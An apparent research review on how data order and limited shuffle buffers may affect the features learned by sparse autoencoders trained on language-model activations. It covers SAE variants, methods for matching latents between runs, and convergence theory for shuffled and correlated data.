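# How training data order and imperfect shuffling affect the features sparse autoencoders learn

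## How a sparse autoencoder is trained and how two of them are compared

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts a person can name. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. The individual coordinates of this vector, called neurons, seldom have one meaning. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Their working hypothesis, called superposition, is that the model stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, so that many concepts overlap on any one neuron. Researchers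 use SAEs to recover these directions.

An SAE trains on billions of activations, one batch at a time, and the language model produces them in the order of the text. Most projects shuffle them only within a buffer of limited size, called a shuffle buffer. It is still unknown whether the quality of the shuffle changes the directions an SAE learns. No published experiment seems to have varied that quality and counted the features that changed, so the evidence is mostly indirect, and much of it comes from studies that compared SAEs for other reasons.

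### The network and its loss

For an activation $x$ with $n$ coordinates, an SAE computes

$$z = W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}, \qquad f(x) = \sigma(z), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder turns $x$ into $M$ numbers, with $M$ usually much larger than $n$. The function $\sigma$ sets most of them to zero, and the decoder rebuilds $x$ from the few that remain. Written out, the reconstruction is a weighted sum,

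$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\, d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$. Hidden unit $i$, with its encoder row and its decoder column, is a latent, and the decoder vectors together are the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons. The word "feature" belongs to the concept that a latent may stand for. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, the paper on a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, keep the two words apart, since a direction that an SAE has learned need not be one that the language model uses.

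Training minimizes a loss of the form

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x)),$$

which is the reconstruction error plus a penalty $S$ on using many latents. At each step the optimizer averages the gradient of this loss over one batch and moves all the weights a little. Lieberum and colleagues used batches of 4,096 activations; Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used 131,072 in most of their experiments.

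With one exception, described below, the loss for each activation does not depend on any other activation. The total loss over a fixed collection is therefore the same in any order, and order can matter only by changing the path the weights take during training. That path could well affect the result, because the loss is not convex. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) notes that the loss has many local optima, and two paths can end in different ones.

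### Four ways to keep the active latents few

The original recipe of Bricken and colleagues combines the rectified linear unit (ReLU) with an L1 penalty:

$$f_i = \max(0, z_i), \qquad S(f) = \sum_i |f_i|.$$

The penalty pushes weak activations to zero, but it also shrinks the strong ones, which makes the reconstruction less accurate. Halving every $f_i$ and doubling every decoder vector would also halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) explains that trainers hold each decoder vector at length one to prevent this.

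Gao and colleagues replace the sparsity penalty with a fixed number of active latents. Their TopK rule sets $f_i = z_i$ if $z_i$ is among the $k$ largest entries of $z$, and $f_i = 0$ otherwise. Every token therefore uses $k$ latents, regardless of how much there is to represent.

Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, pool that budget. For a batch of $B$ activations, numbered $b = 1, \dots, B$, their rule is

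$$f_i^{(b)} = \begin{cases} z_i^{(b)} & \text{if } z_i^{(b)} \text{ is among the } Bk \text{ largest entries in the batch,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

One token may then use a single latent and another more than 80. BatchTopK is the exception mentioned above, because the loss for an activation depends on what else is in the batch. If most of a batch came from one dense text, the tokens of that text would have to share the budget with each other, whereas in a well-mixed batch they could use the part that simpler tokens don't need. This follows from the formula, but Bussmann and colleagues did not test it. After training, they replace the batch rule with a fixed threshold, which is the smallest activation kept in each batch, averaged over several batches.

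JumpReLU, the rule of Rajamanoharan and colleagues, gives each latent its own learned threshold $\theta_i$ and penalizes the number of active latents directly:

$$f_i = z_i\, H(z_i - \theta_i), \qquad S(f) = \lVert f \rVert_0.$$

$H$ is 1 for positive arguments and 0 for negative ones, and $\lVert f \rVert_0$ counts the non-zero entries of $f$. A tiny shift in the threshold $\theta_i$ leaves almost every activation unchanged, so the plain gradient with respect to $\theta_i$ is zero. The method instead estimates a useful gradient from activations whose $z_i$ is in a narrow window around $\theta_i$.

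### Where the activations come from

To collect training data, researchers cut a text corpus into sequences, run the language model over them and record the vector at one chosen place in the model for every token. That place may be the residual stream (the running sum to which every layer adds its output) or the output of one attention or feed-forward block. Gao and colleagues used sequences of 64 tokens, and Bussmann and colleagues used sequences of up to 128. *Towards Monosemanticity* used 8 billion activations in total, and Gemma Scope used between 4 and 16 billion per SAE.

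Neighbouring activations resemble each other, partly because a text usually keeps to one topic, language and register, and partly because the model's attention mechanism carries information from earlier tokens into the vectors of later ones. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) measured the resemblance by projecting each activation onto the space spanned by the activations before it in the same text. With 500 tokens of context, the projection accounted for up to 80% of the variance. Some of that would be expected even if the activations were unrelated, since 500 vectors span a good part of a space with a few thousand dimensions. But the activations were also far more structured over time than an artificial stationary signal built for comparison. Activations also varied with position in the text, with late tokens occupying more dimensions than early ones.

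A batch of 4,096 consecutive activations therefore varies much less than 4,096 drawn from across the corpus, and its average gradient is skewed towards the topics of a few texts. This is indirect evidence about shuffling, because Lubana and colleagues measured the stream and did not compare training orders.

### What can differ between two runs

If two SAEs with the same design differ after training, four things could be responsible. The first is initialization, the random starting weights. The second is batch order, which covers both how activations are grouped into training steps and the sequence of those steps. The third is the set of activations, which differs if one run gets other texts or stops earlier. The fourth is the shuffling method, the rule that produces the batch order. For example, one run may use a full random permutation while the other draws from a small buffer.

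Batch order and shuffling method are easy to confuse. Two runs with the same buffer size but different random draws see the data in different orders, though it is equally well mixed in both. A larger buffer changes how well the data is mixed. An experiment that only redraws the order under one good shuffle measures how much the results vary by chance under that shuffle, but doesn't show the effect of a poor one.

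Papers often describe all of this as using "different random seeds", which doesn't specify what differed between runs. A seed is the number that starts a pseudo-random generator, and the same seed always yields the same random numbers. If one generator supplies both the starting weights and the draws from the buffer, a new seed changes both initialization and batch order. If a script seeds them separately, it may change only one. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, examined the code behind a well-known stability study, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*. The script seeded the global generator once, before training, and the buffer drew its batches from that generator. Each SAE then received its own seed for its weights (42, 43 or 44 by default), so the three SAEs had different initializations but the same batch order.

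Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) describe the same arrangement openly in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. All their runs share the seed that controls sampling, so only initialization differs. Gemma Scope is close to the reverse. Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind team that every SAE in the collection started from the same seed, but Lieberum and colleagues mention that training jobs running at different speeds did not all see the same data, or see it in the same order.

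### Scores for a single SAE

L0 is the average number of active latents per token, $\mathbb{E}\lVert f(x) \rVert_0$. Explained variance measures reconstruction:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert_2^2},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation. A perfect SAE scores 1, and one that always outputs the mean scores 0. Some papers report the fraction of variance unexplained, which is one minus this number.

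Loss recovered looks at the effect on the language model. The evaluator puts $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$, lets the model run on, and records its cross-entropy (CE), the usual measure of how badly it predicts the next token. In the definition of *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024),

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{\text{CE}_{\text{SAE}} - \text{CE}_{\text{original}}}{\text{CE}_{\text{zero}} - \text{CE}_{\text{original}}},$$

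where $\text{CE}_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss when zeros replace the activation. *SAEBench* (2025), a standard benchmark, has L0 and loss recovered as its core metrics. The second is a forgiving one. Zeroing the residual stream wrecks the model so badly, Gao and colleagues argue, that even a poor reconstruction scores high. Their SAE with 16 million latents scored 98.2% on GPT-4, yet GPT-4 with that SAE in place predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of the compute. Moderate damage from a bad shuffle might hardly show in this score.

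A latent is dead if it no longer activates on any input. In practice, researchers choose how long a latent must stay inactive before they count it as dead. Gao and colleagues use 10 million tokens, while Gerasimov and colleagues use 20 consecutive batches, or about 164,000 activations. Without countermeasures, Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die. Bricken and colleagues reset the encoder weights of dead latents to match data that the SAE represents badly. Gao and colleagues initialize the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and add an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents on the leftover reconstruction error. Together, these two methods cut the share of dead latents to 7% in their largest SAE.

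Both remedies could interact with data order, especially when the wait is short. A latent for a rare subject may stop activating only because no text on that subject has appeared for a while, and the auxiliary loss would then start training it towards something else. Poor mixing would lengthen such gaps. This is an inference from the definitions, and none of these papers tests it.

### Matching the latents of two SAEs

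Latent number 5 in one SAE has no reason to correspond to latent number 5 in another. Swap two latents, moving each encoder row along with its decoder column, and the SAE computes exactly the same function. A comparison must therefore find the counterparts first, usually by the cosine similarity of decoder vectors,

$$\cos(d_i, d'_j) = \frac{\langle d_i, d'_j \rangle}{\lVert d_i \rVert_2\, \lVert d'_j \rVert_2},$$

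which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In 768 dimensions, the width of the small open model Pythia-160M, two random directions nearly always have a cosine within 0.1 of zero.

Maximum-cosine matching pairs each latent of the first SAE with its nearest neighbour in the second, with similarity $\max_j \cos(d_i, d'_j)$. Several latents can have the same neighbour. Hungarian matching uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing $\pi$ that maximizes $\sum_i \cos(d_i, d'_{\pi(i)})$. With either method, many studies count a latent as shared if its cosine with its match is at least 0.7, which means an angle of at most about 45 degrees.

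A small case shows how the two rules can disagree. Let the second SAE have three perpendicular decoder vectors and the first have vectors with these cosines to them:

| | $d'_1$ | $d'_2$ | $d'_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $d_1$ | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0 |
| $d_2$ | 0.80 | 0 | 0.60 |
| $d_3$ | 0 | 0.96 | 0.28 |

Maximum-cosine matching pairs both $d_1$ and $d_2$ with $d'_1$, and $d_3$ with $d'_2$. All three similarities exceed 0.7, so all of the first SAE's latents appear to be shared. Hungarian matching can use $d'_1$ only once. The best total is 0.96 + 0.60 + 0.96 = 2.52, which pairs $d_2$ with $d'_3$ at 0.60, below the threshold, so only two of the three latents count as shared. The first SAE has split one direction into two near-copies and has no latent close to $d'_3$. Maximum-cosine matching from the second SAE to the first would also have shown that $d'_3$ lacks a close match, because its highest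 similarity is 0.60.

The choice of rule has made little difference on real SAEs. Paulo and Belrose found the shared fraction essentially unchanged, and the sets of matched latents that Gerasimov and colleagues obtained under the two rules overlapped by 97.8% (intersection over union). But both checks used runs with the same batch order. If changing the order led one SAE to split directions that another keeps whole, the two rules' results would differ in the same way as in the table.

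Details of the criterion matter more. Paulo and Belrose run Hungarian matching twice, on encoder vectors and on decoder vectors, and require the same partner both times with a cosine above 0.7 both times; their figures of 42% shared for a small model and 30% for a large one rest on this stricter test. Song and colleagues use no threshold. Their stability measure, the pairwise mean correlation coefficient, averages the absolute cosines over the best one-to-one matching:

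$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{M} \max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \left| \cos(d_i, d'_{\pi(i)}) \right|.$$

Brzozowski and Chung report a distance, defined as one minus the average signed cosine. An average cosine of 0.8 could mean that every latent has a fair match, or that four fifths have a perfect match and the rest have none. A threshold count would distinguish the two cases, giving 100% for the first and 80% for the second. Many runs allow a finer measure. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs and gave each latent a reappearance rate, the share of the other 95 SAEs that contain a match for it. They call a latent stable if its rate is 95% or more and unstable if it is 5% or less.

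Cosine similarity also depends on the origin. If the activations have a large mean and the decoder vectors lie close to it, the vectors point in roughly the same direction and the cosines between them are high. Brzozowski and Chung clustered activations from Pythia-160M and found an average cosine of 0.362 between cluster centres, which fell to 0.002 after they subtracted the mean.

### Equal reconstruction with different latents

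Two SAEs can have the same reconstruction error but learn different directions. For example, suppose activations are spread evenly around a circle, and an SAE has three latents, one active at a time, with decoder vectors 120 degrees apart. Rotating all three latents by 60 degrees gives a second SAE with the same average error, by symmetry. But each decoder vector in the first SAE is 60 degrees from the nearest one in the second, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so the two SAEs share no features at the 0.7 threshold. Reconstruction error alone therefore cannot show whether weakening the shuffle changed the features.

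Gerasimov and colleagues suspect that much of the variation between real runs has this form. They built synthetic data in 32 dimensions from 100 known directions, 80 of them generic and 20 confined to a single plane. SAEs with different initializations recovered the 80 generic directions almost perfectly. Latents for the crowded plane reappeared in another run only about a quarter of the time, although the runs covered similar planes. SAEs trained on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, behaved similarly. In the main setting, they explained 89% of the variance, and about a tenth of their latents were unstable. Those latents fell in largely the same region of activation space from run to run. The team notes that this mechanism is enough to produce unstable latents but may not account for all of them.

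Song and colleagues adapt a result from sparse coding to show that separate training runs can, in principle, learn the same dictionary. If every code has at most $k$ active latents, the reconstruction is perfect, and no two such codes give the same output, then $k\binom{M}{k}^2$ suitably chosen samples determine the dictionary up to order and scale. In their toy setting ($M = 16$, $k = 3$), that is 940,800 samples. TopK SAEs trained on only 50,000 still recovered the true directions with an average cosine of 0.97, so fewer samples can be enough in practice. The theorem doesn't guarantee agreement between SAEs trained on language models, because these always leave some reconstruction error and, for 16,384 latents and $k = 64$, the number of samples exceeds any possible dataset.

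Even for a single dictionary, reconstruction is an unreliable measure of quality. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) trained several SAE types on synthetic data with known features. Matching-pursuit SAEs, which select their latents one after another, had the best explained variance but learned poor latents. The best latents came from Matryoshka SAEs, which must also reconstruct from nested subsets of their latents and had poor explained variance.

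## What convergence theory says about shuffled, partly shuffled and correlated data

Data order could affect how close an SAE's weights get to a minimum of the loss, and which minimum they approach. Theorists have worked out the first effect in detail for simple losses but know much less about the second. Their theorems do not cover SAEs, so the evidence here is indirect, but it shows how much harm a poor shuffle can do and when it does none.

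### Four ways to order the examples

The usual setting is a fixed set of $n$ examples with the average loss

$$F(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i(w),$$

where $w$ stands for all the weights and $\ell_i$ for the loss on example $i$. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) picks one example at a time and moves the weights against its gradient, $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell_i(w)$, with step size $\eta$. An epoch is $n$ such steps. Safran and Shamir (2019), in *How Good is SGD with Random Shuffling?*, compare four rules for picking the example. The table gives the expected error after $K$ epochs, meaning the loss above its minimum, without constants and logarithms.

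| Rule | How it picks examples | Error after $K$ epochs |
|---|---|---|
| With replacement | An independent random draw at every step | $1/(nK)$ |
| Random reshuffling | A fresh random order in every epoch | $1/(nK^2)$ |
| Shuffle-once | One random order, reused in every epoch | $1/(nK^2)$ |
| Fixed order | The order in which the data arrives, reused in every epoch | $1/K^2$ |

These rates assume a constant step size. They also assume that each $\ell_i$ is convex and $L$-smooth, meaning its gradient changes at most $L$ times as fast as the weights do. The average $F$ must be $\mu$-strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards by at least $\mu$ in every direction, and so has a single minimum. The condition number $\kappa = L/\mu$ is large when the loss curves sharply in some directions and is nearly flat in others.

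All four rates are tight in $n$ and $K$, meaning that for each rule there are problems on which it does no better. The rate for sampling with replacement is classical. Safran and Shamir proved the lower bounds for shuffle-once and for a fixed order, and Mishchenko, Khaled and Richtárik (2020) proved matching upper bounds in *Random Reshuffling*. On quadratic losses, random reshuffling has a smaller error than the table gives, about $1/(nK)^2 + 1/(nK^3)$, so reshuffling every epoch helps there.

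With 1,000 examples and 10 epochs, the table gives 0.0001 for sampling with replacement, 0.00001 for reshuffling and 0.01 for the worst fixed order. The worst fixed order is a hundred times worse than sampling with replacement, and the two become equal only when there are as many epochs as examples.

Reshuffling also needs enough epochs to beat sampling with replacement. Cha, Lee and Yun (2023), in *Tighter Lower Bounds for Shuffling SGD*, worked out how the rate depends on $\kappa$. The error is about $\kappa^2/(nK^2)$ for reshuffling (for a suitable average of the weights) and $\kappa/(nK)$ for sampling with replacement, so reshuffling has the smaller error only if the number of epochs $K$ exceeds $\kappa$. They prove that below that threshold, reshuffling is no faster than sampling with replacement on some problems.

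### Why errors cancel within an epoch

At the minimum of $F$, the gradients of the separate losses add up to zero, but each one is usually nonzero. An epoch without replacement uses every example exactly once, so to first order the updates cancel, whatever order the examples come in. With replacement, some examples come up twice in $n$ steps and others not at all, so the updates don't fully cancel and leave a net change in the weights.

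Yun, Rajput and Sra (2021), in *Minibatch vs Local SGD with Shuffling*, build a proof on this. They write each gradient as its value at the start of the epoch plus a correction, and add up the whole epoch:

$$w_{k+1} = w_k - \eta n \nabla F(w_k) + \eta^2 r_k.$$

One epoch therefore equals one exact gradient step of size $\eta n$ plus a remainder. *Shuffling the Data, Stretching the Step-size* (2026) relies on this decomposition too. The remainder exists because the weights move during the epoch. It depends on the order of the examples because it contains products of one example's curvature with the gradients of earlier examples.

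A rough calculation gives the rates in the table. Suppose the weights start an epoch at the minimum. After some steps they have moved by $\eta$ times the sum of the gradients used so far. In a random order this sum grows to about $\sqrt{n}$, because many of the gradients cancel, but in a bad order, with all the pulls in one direction first, it grows to about $n$. The movement changes the remaining gradients, of which there are up to $n$, so $r_k$ is about $n^{3/2}$ in the random order and $n^2$ in the bad one. Meanwhile, $F$ pulls the weights back by about $\eta n$ times their distance from the minimum. The two effects balance at a distance of about $\eta\sqrt{n}$ for one random order repeated in every epoch, and $\eta n$ for the bad order. The step size must be at least about $1/(nK)$ for the effect of the starting point to fade within $K$ epochs. With this step size the distances are $1/(\sqrt{n}K)$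 and $1/K$, and since the error grows with the square of the distance, the rates are $1/(nK^2)$ and $1/K^2$.

Mishchenko and colleagues describe the movement inside the epoch more closely. After $i$ steps, the weights do not approach the minimum $w_*$ itself. They approach the displaced point

$$w_*^{i} = w_* - \eta \sum_{j=0}^{i-1} \nabla \ell_{\pi_j}(w_*),$$

where $\pi_0, \pi_1, \dots$ is the order of the examples. The weights wander away from $w_*$ during the epoch and return at its end, as the team also observed in experiments. They return only because the compensating examples do arrive. A run that stops before then ends at a displaced point.

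Some orders give faster convergence than random ones. The GraB algorithm uses the gradients from one epoch to order the next so that the running sum stays small. Its error falls as $1/(n^2K^2)$, and Cha and colleagues prove that no method of choosing permutations can improve on this dependence on $n$ and $K$. But GraB needs gradients from at least one earlier epoch, which an SAE trained on a stream of new activations doesn't have.

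### A single pass

SAE projects usually use each activation once, so $K = 1$ and the first three rates in the table are all $1/n$. The fourth is 1, so it doesn't guarantee any progress. If the examples are independent draws from one distribution, the first three rates agree because the draws are still independent after shuffling. A single pass over them is therefore equivalent to drawing a fresh example from the distribution at every step. This is i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) sampling.

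Activations from the same text are not independent, but a full shuffle of a fixed collection puts them in a uniformly random order. Over one pass, this is hardly different from drawing at random from the collection. A perfect shuffle therefore makes single-pass training as good as i.i.d. sampling, but no better. The interesting question for SAEs is how much worse training on a partly shuffled stream is.

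Recent work confirms that there is little to gain beyond it. Liu (2026), in *Random Reshuffling for Smooth Convex Optimization*, studied losses that are convex but need not be strongly convex. Earlier proofs for reshuffling required a step size below about $1/(nL)$, which is far smaller than anyone uses when $n$ is large, and with few epochs they gave reshuffling a worse guarantee than plain SGD. Liu removed both defects. For any step size below $2/L$, the error of the averaged weights is at most of order

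$$\frac{D^2}{(2-\eta L)\,\eta n K} + \min\{1,\ \eta n L\}\,\frac{\eta\,\sigma_*^2}{(2-\eta L)^2},$$

where $D$ is the distance from the starting point to the minimum and $\sigma_*^2$ is the mean squared gradient of the single examples at the minimum. The first term is what remains of the starting point, and the second is noise. For sampling with replacement the bound is the same without the factor $\min\{1, \eta n L\}$, so reshuffling is never worse. But with billions of examples $\eta n L$ is far above 1 at any ordinary step size, the factor equals 1, and the two bounds coincide. With the best step size for each method, they coincide until the number of epochs passes a threshold proportional to $n$.

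### Blocks of similar examples

The cost of a poor order is easy to compute in a problem with one weight and two kinds of example, whose losses are $(w-1)^2/2$ and $(w+1)^2/2$. The average loss is lowest at $w = 0$. Safran and Shamir use the same kind of problem, two quadratics with opposite pulls, to prove their lower bound for reshuffling. With step size 0.1, an update is

$$w \leftarrow 0.9\,w + 0.1\,a,$$

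where $a$ is 1 for the first kind of example and $-1$ for the second. Suppose the stream consists of $m$ examples of the first kind, then $m$ of the second, and so on. One block shrinks the old weight by the factor $q = 0.9^m$ and moves it towards $a$ by the rest, $1-q$. After many cycles the weight at the end of each cycle settles at

$$w = -\frac{1-q}{1+q}.$$

For i.i.d. draws the weight never settles, but its variance $V$ satisfies $V = 0.81V + 0.01$, which gives a standard deviation of 0.23.

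| Order | Typical distance from the optimum | Loss above the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Strict alternation | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| i.i.d. draws | 0.23 | 0.026 |
| Blocks of 10 | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| Blocks of 100 | almost 1 | 0.50 |

Strict alternation beats random draws because each update is immediately followed by one in the opposite direction. In blocks of 100, training on one kind of example erases the effect of the other. Each update keeps nine tenths of the old weight, so the weight reflects roughly the last ten examples, and a block much longer than that determines it completely. With a step size of 0.01, the weight reflects roughly the last 100 examples, and blocks of 10 leave it only 0.05 from the optimum, compared with 0.07 for i.i.d. draws. The harm therefore depends on how long the blocks are relative to the number of recent examples the weight reflects.

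A shuffle buffer helps in this problem if it is longer than the blocks. Suppose the blocks are again 100 examples long, the step size is 0.1, and the trainer fills, shuffles and empties the buffer before refilling it. If the buffer holds exactly one block, shuffling changes nothing. If it holds 200 examples, one block of each kind, the typical distance at the end of each buffer drops from almost 1 to 0.22, about the same as for i.i.d. draws. The buffer here only needs to hold one full cycle of the data's variation, not the whole dataset.

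The damage is also reversible. Less than 1% of the old displacement remains 50 steps after a switch to a well-mixed stream. Shrinking the step size also removes the displacement. With a step size of $1/t$ at step $t$, the weight is the mean of all the values of $a$ so far, and when the data comes in blocks of 100, the weight is within 0.01 of the optimum after 10,000 steps.

SAE training differs from this problem in that each step averages over thousands of activations. If one text fits into a single batch, the clustering lies inside the steps and mainly makes them noisier. The standard formula for samples that come in groups gives the variance of a batch average as

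$$\frac{v}{B}\,\bigl(1 + (s-1)\rho\bigr),$$

where $v$ is the variance of a single example, $B$ the batch size, $s$ the group size and $\rho$ the correlation within a group. For 4,096 activations from four texts of 1,024 tokens, with a correlation of 0.1 between gradients from the same text, the average is as noisy as that of about 40 independent activations. The value 0.1 is only an illustration, and the true one surely varies between latents. Clustering on a larger scale, such as a long run of source code followed by a long run of news, would act like the blocks.

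### Incomplete shuffles

Meng, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Convergence Analysis of Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Shuffling*, measured the quality of a shuffle directly. Their shuffling error $\epsilon$ is the total variation distance between the orders that a shuffling method produces and uniformly random orders. This is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two assign to any one event. It is 0 for a perfect shuffle and at most 1. For smooth non-convex losses with bounded gradients, they prove that the average squared gradient after $K$ epochs is at most of order

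$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{nK}} + \frac{\log n}{n} + \frac{n\,\epsilon^2}{B},$$

where $B$ is the number of examples per step across all machines. The last term is the price of an imperfect shuffle. If $\epsilon \le \sqrt{B}/n$, it is at most $1/n$, and the convergence rate survives.

No SAE project with an ordinary shuffle buffer comes close to meeting this condition. For 4 billion activations in batches of 4,096, the permitted error is 0.000000016. If the buffer holds the first $C$ activations, the whole first batch must come from them, whereas in a uniformly random order this would happen with a probability of at most $(C/n)^B$. The shuffling error is therefore at least $1 - (C/n)^B$. Even if the buffer held half of all the data, this would differ from 1 by less than $10^{-1000}$. The last term of the bound is then about a million, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

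A large error doesn't show that buffers do harm, because total variation distance counts every difference between two ways of ordering the data, including differences that don't affect training. If the activations were already independent draws, a run without any shuffle would also have an error near 1, yet it would train as well as any other. The condition is therefore sufficient for a good result but far from necessary. Meng and colleagues did not test degrees of insufficient shuffling, but they did compare global shuffling with local shuffling, in which each machine reorders only its own share of the data. Global shuffling converged faster for a small neural network on CIFAR-10, a set of labelled photographs, while the two were similar for logistic regression.

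In *Stochastic Gradient Descent without Full Data Shuffle*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2022) trained linear classifiers and image networks on data sorted by label, with, for example, all negative cases before all positive ones. Without a shuffle, the models were much less accurate than with a full one. They then tried a sliding window, which fills a buffer from the stream, then repeatedly trains on a random item from the buffer and replaces it with the next item in the stream. With a buffer of 10% of the dataset, this did better than no shuffle but worse than a full one. Items from early in the file tend to leave the buffer early, so most negative cases still came before most positive ones. On data already in random order, training without a shuffle did about as well as training with a full one.

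Xu and colleagues' method, CorgiPile, reads randomly chosen blocks of the file into a buffer, shuffles the examples within the buffer, and trains on them. Because the blocks come from all over the file, each buffer resembles the whole dataset, even though each block does not. On the sorted data, CorgiPile matched the accuracy of a full shuffle with buffers that Xu and colleagues report were 1% to 10% of the dataset. On ImageNet, a large image collection, it converged 1.5 times as fast as a full shuffle because it reads the disk more efficiently.

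An SAE's shuffle buffer can resemble either CorgiPile or the sliding window, depending on the order of the texts. If the language model reads texts in random order, each text is like a randomly chosen block, and the buffer mixes activations from a random sample of the corpus, as CorgiPile does. If the corpus is sorted by source or date, the buffer acts like the sliding window and doesn't remove the slow drift. The order of the texts may therefore matter as much as the size of the buffer. This is an argument by analogy, since Xu and colleagues measured the accuracy of classifiers and did not examine the networks' internal representations.

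### Dictionary learning on a dependent stream

One branch of the theory is closer to SAEs. Online dictionary learning also looks for a set of directions whose sparse combinations rebuild the data, and it also reads the data as a stream. The standard algorithm, by Mairal and colleagues, has no encoder. When a group of data vectors $X_t$ arrives, it finds the best sparse codes under the current dictionary $W_{t-1}$ by solving

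$$H_t = \arg\min_{H}\ \lVert X_t - W_{t-1}H \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert H \rVert_1,$$

and then it chooses the new dictionary $W_t$ that best rebuilds all the data so far from the codes already found. Two running averages, of $H_tH_t^{\top}$ and $H_tX_t^{\top}$, are enough for this, so the algorithm need not store past data. For i.i.d. data, Mairal and colleagues proved that the dictionary converges to a critical point of the expected loss, where the gradient is zero.

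*Online Matrix Factorization for Markovian Data and Applications to Network Dictionary Learning* (Lyu, Needell and Balzano, 2019) extends the result to dependent data. It assumes that the stream is a function of a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its present one. The chain must be able to reach every state, must not run in a fixed cycle, and must settle into one long-run distribution fast enough. The data and the dictionary must be bounded, and the loss must be smooth. The running average of $H_tH_t^{\top}$ must also stay well away from singular, which roughly means that every dictionary element remains in use. Under these assumptions, the dictionary still converges to the set of critical points with probability 1, without any shuffling.

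When data are correlated, the distribution of the next item given the recent ones can be far from the long-run distribution. If the current item comes from a legal text, the next one probably does too. The i.i.d. proof bounds the expected change in the loss given everything up to the present, and this bound can fail for dependent data. Lyu and colleagues instead condition on the more distant past. Given only what the stream contained up to, say, $\sqrt{t}$ steps ago, the distribution of the next item is close enough to the long-run one for the sums in the proof to stay finite.

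This is consistent with the example of the two quadratics, because the theorem covers algorithms that give each new item less and less weight. With the usual choice of weights, $1/t$, every item counts equally in the end, so the influence of any one stretch of text shrinks to zero. An optimizer with a constant step size always gives most weight to recent data. The theorem also describes the limit of an endless stream, whereas an SAE run is finite.

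Lyu and colleagues also showed what can happen before that limit. They learned two dictionaries of 100 small image patches from *Cycle*, a lithograph by M. C. Escher, one using patches drawn at random from the whole picture and the other using patches from a random walk across it. After a few iterations, the dictionary from the walk looked more localized, because the walk had covered only part of the picture. They also learned dictionaries from simulated magnets, which are grids of spins that change one at a time. Sampling the same simulation more often generally made the loss fall faster, because it provided more data. At the lowest temperature, however, where the grid barely changes, progress was slower when they sampled every 1,000 steps than when they sampled every 10,000. They attribute this to overfitting to nearly identical grids.

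These experiments are the theoretical work most relevant to the question about SAEs, because correlated data visibly changed the learned dictionary. But the comparison was by eye, without matching elements between runs, and used dictionaries of 100 elements with non-negative entries.

Alacaoglu and Lyu (2023) proved a similar result for gradient methods in *Convergence of First-Order Methods for Constrained Nonconvex Optimization with Dependent Data*. They studied SGD with constraints on the weights, SGD with momentum, and AdaGrad, which adapts its step size to past gradients. With dependent data, these methods need about $1/\varepsilon^4$ samples to bring the gradient (suitably defined for constrained weights) down to a size of $\varepsilon$, the same as for i.i.d. data up to logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound for constrained problems with dependent data was $1/\varepsilon^8$.

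A stream of texts in random order roughly meets the mixing condition in these theorems, since activations from different texts are nearly independent, but a sorted corpus does not. The other assumptions fit SAEs less well. TopK and JumpReLU switch latents on and off abruptly, which violates the smoothness assumption. Alacaoglu and Lyu also require the set of permitted weights to be convex, and the set of unit-length decoder vectors is not.

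### Non-convex losses and the choice of a minimum

SAE losses are not convex, so theorists usually aim only for a stationary point, where the gradient is close to zero. SGD with independent draws needs about $1/\varepsilon^4$ gradients to reach a gradient of size $\varepsilon$. Mishchenko and colleagues prove that reshuffling needs about $n/\varepsilon^2 + \sqrt{n}/\varepsilon^3$, which is fewer only when $\varepsilon$ is below $1/\sqrt{n}$. *Permutation-Based SGD* (2021) reports the same threshold. Reaching it takes about $n^2$ gradients, or $n$ epochs, which is infeasible with billions of activations.

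Newer results have not changed this for a single pass. *A Unified Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Data Permutations* (2025) covers non-convex losses under many ways of ordering the data. For random reshuffling, the smallest squared gradient over $K$ epochs is at most of order

$$\frac{F_0}{\eta n K} + \eta^2 L^2 n\, \varsigma^2, \qquad \text{with } \eta \le \frac{1}{32Ln},$$

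where $F_0$ is the initial loss above its minimum and $\varsigma^2$ measures how much the gradients of the examples differ. With one epoch and the largest permitted step, the first term is $32LF_0$. But any $L$-smooth loss already has a squared gradient of at most $2LF_0$ at the starting point, so the bound adds nothing when $K = 1$. For well-mixed single-pass training, the i.i.d. theory remains the useful one.

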